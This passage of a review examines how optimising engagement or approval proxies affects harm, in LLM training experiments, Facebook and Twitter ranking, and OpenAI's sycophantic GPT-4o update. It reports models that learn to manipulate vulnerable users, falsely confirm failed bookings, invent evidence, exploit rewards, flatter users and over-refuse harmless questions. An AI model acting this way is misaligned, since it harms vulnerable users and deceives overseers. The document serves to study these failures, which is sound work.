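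The sales result is much weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that raised misrepresentation by 14%, Llama's share of choices rose by 5.9 points, a relative increase of 12%, so benefit and harm grew at about the same rate. The rise in misrepresentation amounted to about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training in two of its three runs, so the whole rise comes from the other run. The abstract also pairs election figures from different models, a gain in votes from Llama and a rise in disinformation from Qwen.

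Training did not always increase harm. The audience preferred the social media posts Llama wrote after training, yet those posts contained less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

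El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements by labelling 20 messages by hand for each kind of harm. They agreed with it on 18 of the 20 in most categories and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. Twenty messages are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest message in 100, and that error rate would account for Qwen's entire starting rate in sales. GPT-4o also flagged populist rhetoric, which rose from 23% to 25% of Llama's campaign statements and from 27% to 30% of Qwen's. El and Zou accept that populism can reflect real public feeling, so not everyone would count this as harm.

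The benefit is easier to confirm. Real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the simulated share. However, nobody had the option of buying nothing, so one seller's gain was the other's loss. If both sellers trained their models the same way, neither would win more customers, but the customers would still read more false claims.

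### Models that learn which users to harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was mostly harmless at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users tempted by drugs or violence and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

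Every user in these first experiments rated harmful replies highly, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only some users did so. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

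Of the experiments on language models, this experiment comes closest to the full claim of extreme harm for a small gain. If a rating is either 0 or 1, harming 2% of users can raise the average rating by at most 0.02, but one of those users might relapse into addiction. The gain is small because so few users are affected, not because approval levels off. A model can pursue even this small gain because it can give different replies to different users without lowering its ratings from the other 98%.

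Harm to so few users is also hard to detect. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing safety data into the training improved scores on such tests but hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when 75% of the training data was safety data. Filtering worked better in some settings. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began to talk customers out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

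High approval does not always require harm. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on three of the same tasks and had a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, score the harm. Half of the users were vulnerable. In the therapy conversations, the three largest models of the Qwen1.5 family ended with similar approval but did very different amounts of harm. In the smallest of the three, harm did not increase until the second half of training, when it rose sharply.

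Larger models did less harm in the therapy conversations, but more when a general-purpose assistant gave advice or discussed politics. In the advice task, telling the assistant that it was a therapist removed this link between size and harm. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two mid-sized models that had never had safety training, and these did about as much harm in therapy conversations as the smallest safety-trained models. Safety training, rather than size alone, therefore seems to explain why the larger models did less harm in those conversations.

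The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues took 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. This gives some protection to a model that starts out safe, because a reply it almost never writes is unlikely to be among the five.

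### How harm grows during training

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) counted false claims at several stages of training to see how optimisation strength affects harm. Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check whether the prosecutor had invented any. The score was how much a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose after three rounds of argument.

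The results below are for a juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt, so the largest possible rise was 90 points.

| Model | Rise in belief before training | Rise after 100 training steps | Invented claims per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49 points | 86 points | From about 1 to more than 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 points | 86 points | From about 1 to more than 6 |

The harm grew sixfold, but persuasion also rose a great deal, so the experiment supports only the first half of the claim. It stopped just as the second half could have been tested, when the score had at most 4 points left to gain and further fabrication could have added almost nothing to it. The gain in persuasion was a benefit only from the prosecutor's point of view, because the score did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

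In an analysis of 8,800 trials, Wei and colleagues found that false information and distorted evidence were associated with some of the largest shifts in belief, but so were appeals to logic. The score rewarded both honest and dishonest arguments. Some of the false claims may have been mistakes, because the models became worse during training at recognising which of their claims were not in the evidence. Extra training made them almost perfect at recognising such claims, but they still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

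Harm can also level off. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters* describes harsher training that directly rewards harmful replies instead of leaving harm out of the measure.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), models with this training complied with 27% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11% for normally trained models. Compliance rose with more training steps but levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000.

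### Training, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise a score without changing the model. They can have it write *n* replies and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n* selection), or keep rewriting the prompt until the replies score better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares these methods with training, using a calculation instead of new experiments. In its example, a model can give only five replies, and two scorers each make a mistake.

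| Reply | How often the model gives it | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true quality starts at 0.31. Scorer A overrates the two rarest replies. Keeping the reply it rates highest out of 8 raises average quality to 0.68, because reply c usually wins. With 100 replies, d or e nearly always wins. The average score rises from 0.78 to 0.95, but quality falls to 0.29. With 4,096 replies, the score rises another 5% and quality falls to 0.10.

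The paper represents training with a formula that can move probability freely between the replies. Quality peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The paper represents prompting with a more restricted formula, and quality ends at 0.60 because this formula cannot move enough probability to reply e. But prompting is not always safer. With scorer B, it lowers quality to 0.04, because scorer B overrates the most common reply and even a restricted method can make that reply more common. The damage therefore depends on which replies the scorer misjudges and how easily each method can make them more common. The final quality values also depend on how strongly each method was applied, so they don't rank the methods in general.

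A prompt is easy to read and undo, but one bad instruction affects every later reply. In a real case the paper describes, a rewritten prompt made a model's explanations copy the vocabulary the scorer rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, while the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same. The higher score brought no benefit, though this case involved no measured harm either.

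In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that both training and selection make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs if agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high scores. For example, if a model agrees with a false belief in 10% of its replies, and these are also the highest-scoring 10%, the highest-scoring of eight replies will agree with the user 57% of the time.

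In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared training, best-of-*n* selection and repeated prompting. They gave each method the same number of attempts to score well under simulated regulations and counted how many known loopholes it found. On rules based on real ones, training found 61% of the loopholes, selection 54% and repeated prompting 43%. On fictional rules, selection found 61% and training 52%.

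### Adding a separate harm score

The best-known way to add a harm term to a language model's training is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harm separately, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, and developers train one scoring model on each set of judgements. The language model then maximises average helpfulness subject to a ceiling on average harm. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the algorithm enforces the ceiling by maximising

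helpfulness − price × (harm − ceiling)

and adjusting the price during training.

The ceiling applies to average harm, so a model can stay below it while giving a few very harmful replies if the rest are harmless enough. The method also does not guarantee that the finished model will stay below the ceiling. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including one that guarantees safety with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average.

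Wei and colleagues tested a fixed penalty in their trials, subtracting 0.3 from the prosecutor's score for each kind of forbidden tactic that a judge model found. A tactic therefore increased the score only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 points. The prompt explained which tactics were forbidden. Some models first learned to imitate honest arguments by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

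| Training | Model | Change in persuasion | Change in forbidden tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion score only | Qwen3-4B | +76% | More than +25% |
| Persuasion score only | Qwen3-8B | +132% | More than +25% |
| With penalty | Qwen3-4B | +27% | −57% |
| With penalty | Qwen3-8B | +26% | −55% |
| Honest examples, then penalty | Qwen3-4B | +31% | −72% |
| Honest examples, then penalty | Qwen3-8B | +49% | −61% |

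The comparison is rough, because the runs with a penalty used a different prompt and lasted twice as long. But the penalty reduced persuasion substantially, so the forbidden tactics had been adding more than a tiny gain. Honest examples without a penalty worked only briefly, because further training on persuasion alone brought many of the tactics back.

Most of the improvement came from a fall in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove. One possible reason is that the penalty counted each kind of tactic only once per trial, so a prosecutor that had already invented one claim could invent five more without a larger penalty. The same model also played the juror, set the penalties and measured the results. Part of the reported fall in forbidden tactics may therefore be a shift to tactics that the model failed to notice.

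Increasing a penalty does little to prevent harms the penalty does not cover. When Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their simulated regulations by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found almost as many as it had under the original penalties, presumably because a loophole is a way to avoid the listed penalties. Developers can make a more precise correction for a harm they can identify. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction for agreeing replies that keeps training from increasing sycophancy.

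A safety score can also cause harm if it leaves out benefit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusal, so the models learned to refuse harmless questions too. Another also checked for keywords from a correct answer. A much larger model judged whether each reply exploited the reward, and compared its quality with that of the smaller model's reply before reinforcement learning.

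| Model size | Reward | Replies that exploited the reward | Change in quality (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Favours refusal | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 2 billion parameters | Also checks the answer | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32 billion parameters | Favours refusal | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 32 billion parameters | Also checks the answer | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With the reward that favoured refusal, 55% of the largest model's replies were worse than before. Checking the answer as well reduced this to 26%. Yao and colleagues then added points for describing what was in the image and a penalty for inventing things. This check also relied on keywords, and it slightly raised the share of the smallest model's replies that exploited the reward, from 25.5% to 27.7%. On ambiguous questions, the share rose from 31% to 37%. In a separate task about charts, they replaced the keyword check with a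 model that could look at the image, and exploitation fell.

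## Deployed ranking systems and chatbots

Companies optimise engagement and approval in products that hundreds of millions of people use. Social media sites choose posts by predicting what each user will click on, share or comment on, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These companies can measure benefit and harm on a larger scale than any laboratory can, but they publish little of what they find. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents, which often give the direction of an effect without its size.

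A typical feed gives each post a score such as

score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × P(like) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × P(comment) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × P(share)

where each P is the predicted chance that the user will take that action and each *w* is a weight that engineers choose. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They describe a weighted sum like this as the core of the usual ranking system, to which engineers may add hundreds of other terms. Most platforms also give substantial weight to measures of quality, for instance by lowering the score of clickbait, so few feeds now run on a pure benefit proxy.

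### Facebook's angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook's users were posting and commenting less, and its engineers gave extra weight to actions that seemed to show strong feeling. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article that draws on leaked documents, that each of the five new emoji reactions counted as much as five likes. An employee warned that this might let in more spam and clickbait. Facebook later lowered the weights in stages.

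| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Under the 2017 weights, a post that would attract 60 likes and 20 angry reactions earns 160 points and ranks above a post that would attract 100 likes. With the angry weight at zero, it earns 60. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, so the formula could count their dislike as a benefit. This is worse than leaving harm out of an objective, because the formula gave posts points for a sign of harm.

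In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts and on political and health misinformation. When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions in its ranking to zero, they found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. One document reported no effect on how active users were.

If that is right, the last bit of weight on anger had not measurably increased engagement, which supports the benefit half of the claim. The evidence for the harm half is weaker, because Merrill and Oremus give no figure for the fall in misinformation. Around the same time, Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. Any of these changes could have affected misinformation or hidden a small loss of activity.

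Anger also contributed little to the total. In a typical week users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, the "angry" clicks would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Reason and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* both criticised the Post for concentrating on anger when the other reactions had the same extra weight. This small share helps to explain why activity did not fall, but it is a poorer guide to the harm, because the angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts.

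Facebook also had a harm term of sorts, which could halve a post's score when its software classified the post as bad. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Because the penalty removed only a fixed share of the score, a post with a billion points would stay at the top of the feed even after losing half of them.

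### Comments, shares and political posts

The extra weight on reactions was part of a larger change. In January 2018 Facebook told its product managers to increase "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like earned one point under this measure, a reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The company had some evidence for its choices from a survey which, according to the Texas television station KVIA, asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful.

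The formula scored a quarrel the same as a friendly conversation. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes.

The change did bring some benefit. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

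Some of the harm came from people changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. An ordinary experiment would not detect this, because even if Facebook ranks posts differently for two groups of users, both groups draw on the same supply of posts, and a shift towards angrier posts affects them equally. Comparisons over time include the shift, but also the effects of other events. For example, insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence. In an internal memo, Facebook argued that political polarisation in the US began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media is widely used.

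#### Removing predicted shares

One part of the MSI ranking, called downstream MSI, raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that reducing this part for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Under that rule, Facebook would make the change only if it barely lowered MSI, which amounts to giving harm from those posts very little weight.

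A leaked plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes how the company intended to measure the trade-off. For a month, in most of the countries it considered most at risk of violence, one group of users would get a feed that ranked every post without downstream MSI. Two other groups would get different limits on resharing, and a fourth would be the control. Staff would compare misinformation and inflammatory content with MSI and sessions, the number of times people open Facebook. The plan refers to "proven effects on misinformation" from the earlier change but gives no figures for harm or engagement.

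In 2021 the company went further with political posts. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), *Political Content in Feeds*, announced that tests would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares. According to an internal document that the Wall Street Journal later obtained, Facebook had removed all the weight on those predictions. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is* summarises the Journal's report that people used Facebook less as a result and the company accepted the loss. Without the size of that loss, nobody can tell whether the weight had increased engagement a little or a lot. In May 2022 Stepanov and Gupta reported that users in the tests said they saw less content they did not value, and by July the change was worldwide.

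Zuckerberg and the board had meanwhile ordered a much stronger measure, which pushed posts on "sensitive" topics as far down the feed as possible. Under this measure, views of established news outlets fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. Most users wanted at least as much political content as they already had. Heavy demotion had a "high and inefficient cost", according to an internal analysis quoted in The Washington Times (2023), and by summer 2022 the company had settled on a milder approach. The stronger measure had penalised whole topics, though only some of the posts on them were harmful.

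Social Media Today reports that politics fell from 6% of views in the feed around the 2020 election to under 3%. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) analysed more than five million posts by 40 news organisations and found that news lost readers too. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, the company had decided by September 2025 to treat political posts more like other posts.

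Nearly all of the internal evidence up to 2021 comes from Frances Haugen, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents from her. Someone in that job would probably have collected more documents about harm than about rankings that worked well.

### Tests with figures for engagement

Cunningham and colleagues list several experiments in which platforms recorded how a change in ranking affected use. In a few of these, the platforms also recorded an effect on harm.

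| Change | Effect on use | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms | Views up about 0.4% after a month, activity lower after two years | No figure |
| YouTube lowers "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, recovered by three months | No figure |
| Facebook ranks political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" | No figure | Views of misinformation down 12% in 15 days |
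| Facebook shows newest posts first | Time on site down 20% over three months | Share of views going to untrustworthy sources up 70% |
| Instagram shows newest posts first | Time on site down 10% over three months | Share of views going to untrustworthy sources up 20% |

The first row comes closest to a test of leaving out a harm term. The gain was tiny and later became a loss. Merrill and Oremus describe what is probably the same experiment and say its users saw more misinformation, more low-quality posts and more "sexual/shocking" content, again without figures. The terms that mattered most for activity dealt with clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts.

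Facebook's and YouTube's results both depend on how long the effects are measured. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced engagement. Over two years, users apparently grew tired of the worse feed, so the harm eventually lowered the benefit proxy, as with the app that loses users by sending too many notifications. But a false rumour that users enjoy may harm other people without reducing activity.

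*Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article from November 2020, describes another test, in which Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened the site less often, and the team tried a different approach. In this test, reducing harm also reduced engagement, at least in the short run, though the article gives no figures for either change.

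By contrast, people given newest-first feeds spent less time on the site, and a larger share of what they saw was untrustworthy. If the number of posts Facebook users saw fell by a fifth, as their time on the site did, they still saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts. This shows that a platform can reduce benefit and increase harm by switching its ranking off. It doesn't show that maximising engagement is safe, because the ordinary feed already included terms for quality.

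The newest-first feeds also did not change how polarised users were. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* suggests that three months may be too short to see a change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes in ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Averages may also hide larger effects on a few people. For example, a dieting video that is harmless to most viewers may harm someone with an eating disorder. Similarly, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained harmed only a small group of users.

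### An audit of Twitter

Facebook's documents do not show whether its ranking promoted angry posts or people wanted them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the US. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order, so a tweet's position did not reveal which list it came from.

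The table gives the difference between the two lists, in standard deviations of the newest-first list. A positive number means the algorithm's choices scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
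| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the newest-first tweets, but more welcome than only 52% of them. The benefit was very small overall, and negative for political tweets, when measured by what users said they wanted. It was large when measured by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a newest-first feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the algorithm's feed. Whether the benefit half of the claim holds on Twitter therefore depends on whether benefit means engagement or what users said they wanted.

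The increases in anger and hostility are moderate. The audit covers only a single moment, so it can't show whether a worse opinion of opponents lasts beyond the survey, or how much the algorithm has changed what people write and whom they follow. Changes in writing and following could also affect the newest-first list, which would make the measured difference smaller than the algorithm's full effect. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

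Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets they had most wanted to see among the roughly 20 on the other two lists. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But partisanship fell mostly because the list dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility fell mostly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users' stated preferences are also a proxy, and they leave out harm to people the user dislikes. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the list contained much less of it and did not show people more tweets from their own side.

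A platform could not easily copy either list. The researchers knew each person's answer for every tweet, but a platform has to predict the answers. One company at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' answers.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions the following Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day to complete.

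In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

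So the objective already contained a signal that discouraged the harm, but the relative weight of that signal fell. As an invented example, suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal but 5 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 15% of the total weight, the flattering reply scores 0.95 points lower overall, and training discourages flattery. At 30%, it scores 0.1 points higher, and training encourages flattery. Two new signals that each behave like user ratings and each take 15% of the weight could therefore pass separate tests but encourage flattery when combined. OpenAI did say that each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

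The tests before release mostly measured benefit. Scores on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

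The episode is good evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse, as in the laboratory experiments on user feedback. It does not show how large either effect was, because OpenAI published neither the size of the gain in approval nor a count of harmful conversations. The explanation of the cause is also the company's own early assessment. Several changes went out together, so the new ratings signal may have contributed less to the result than the first account implied. The model was in full use for only a few days, too short a time to learn whether users would have tired of the flattery.

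OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the model did well in user comparisons. Under this policy, a few testers' doubts could stop a release however much users liked the model. In April, the company had weighed such doubts against users' approval.
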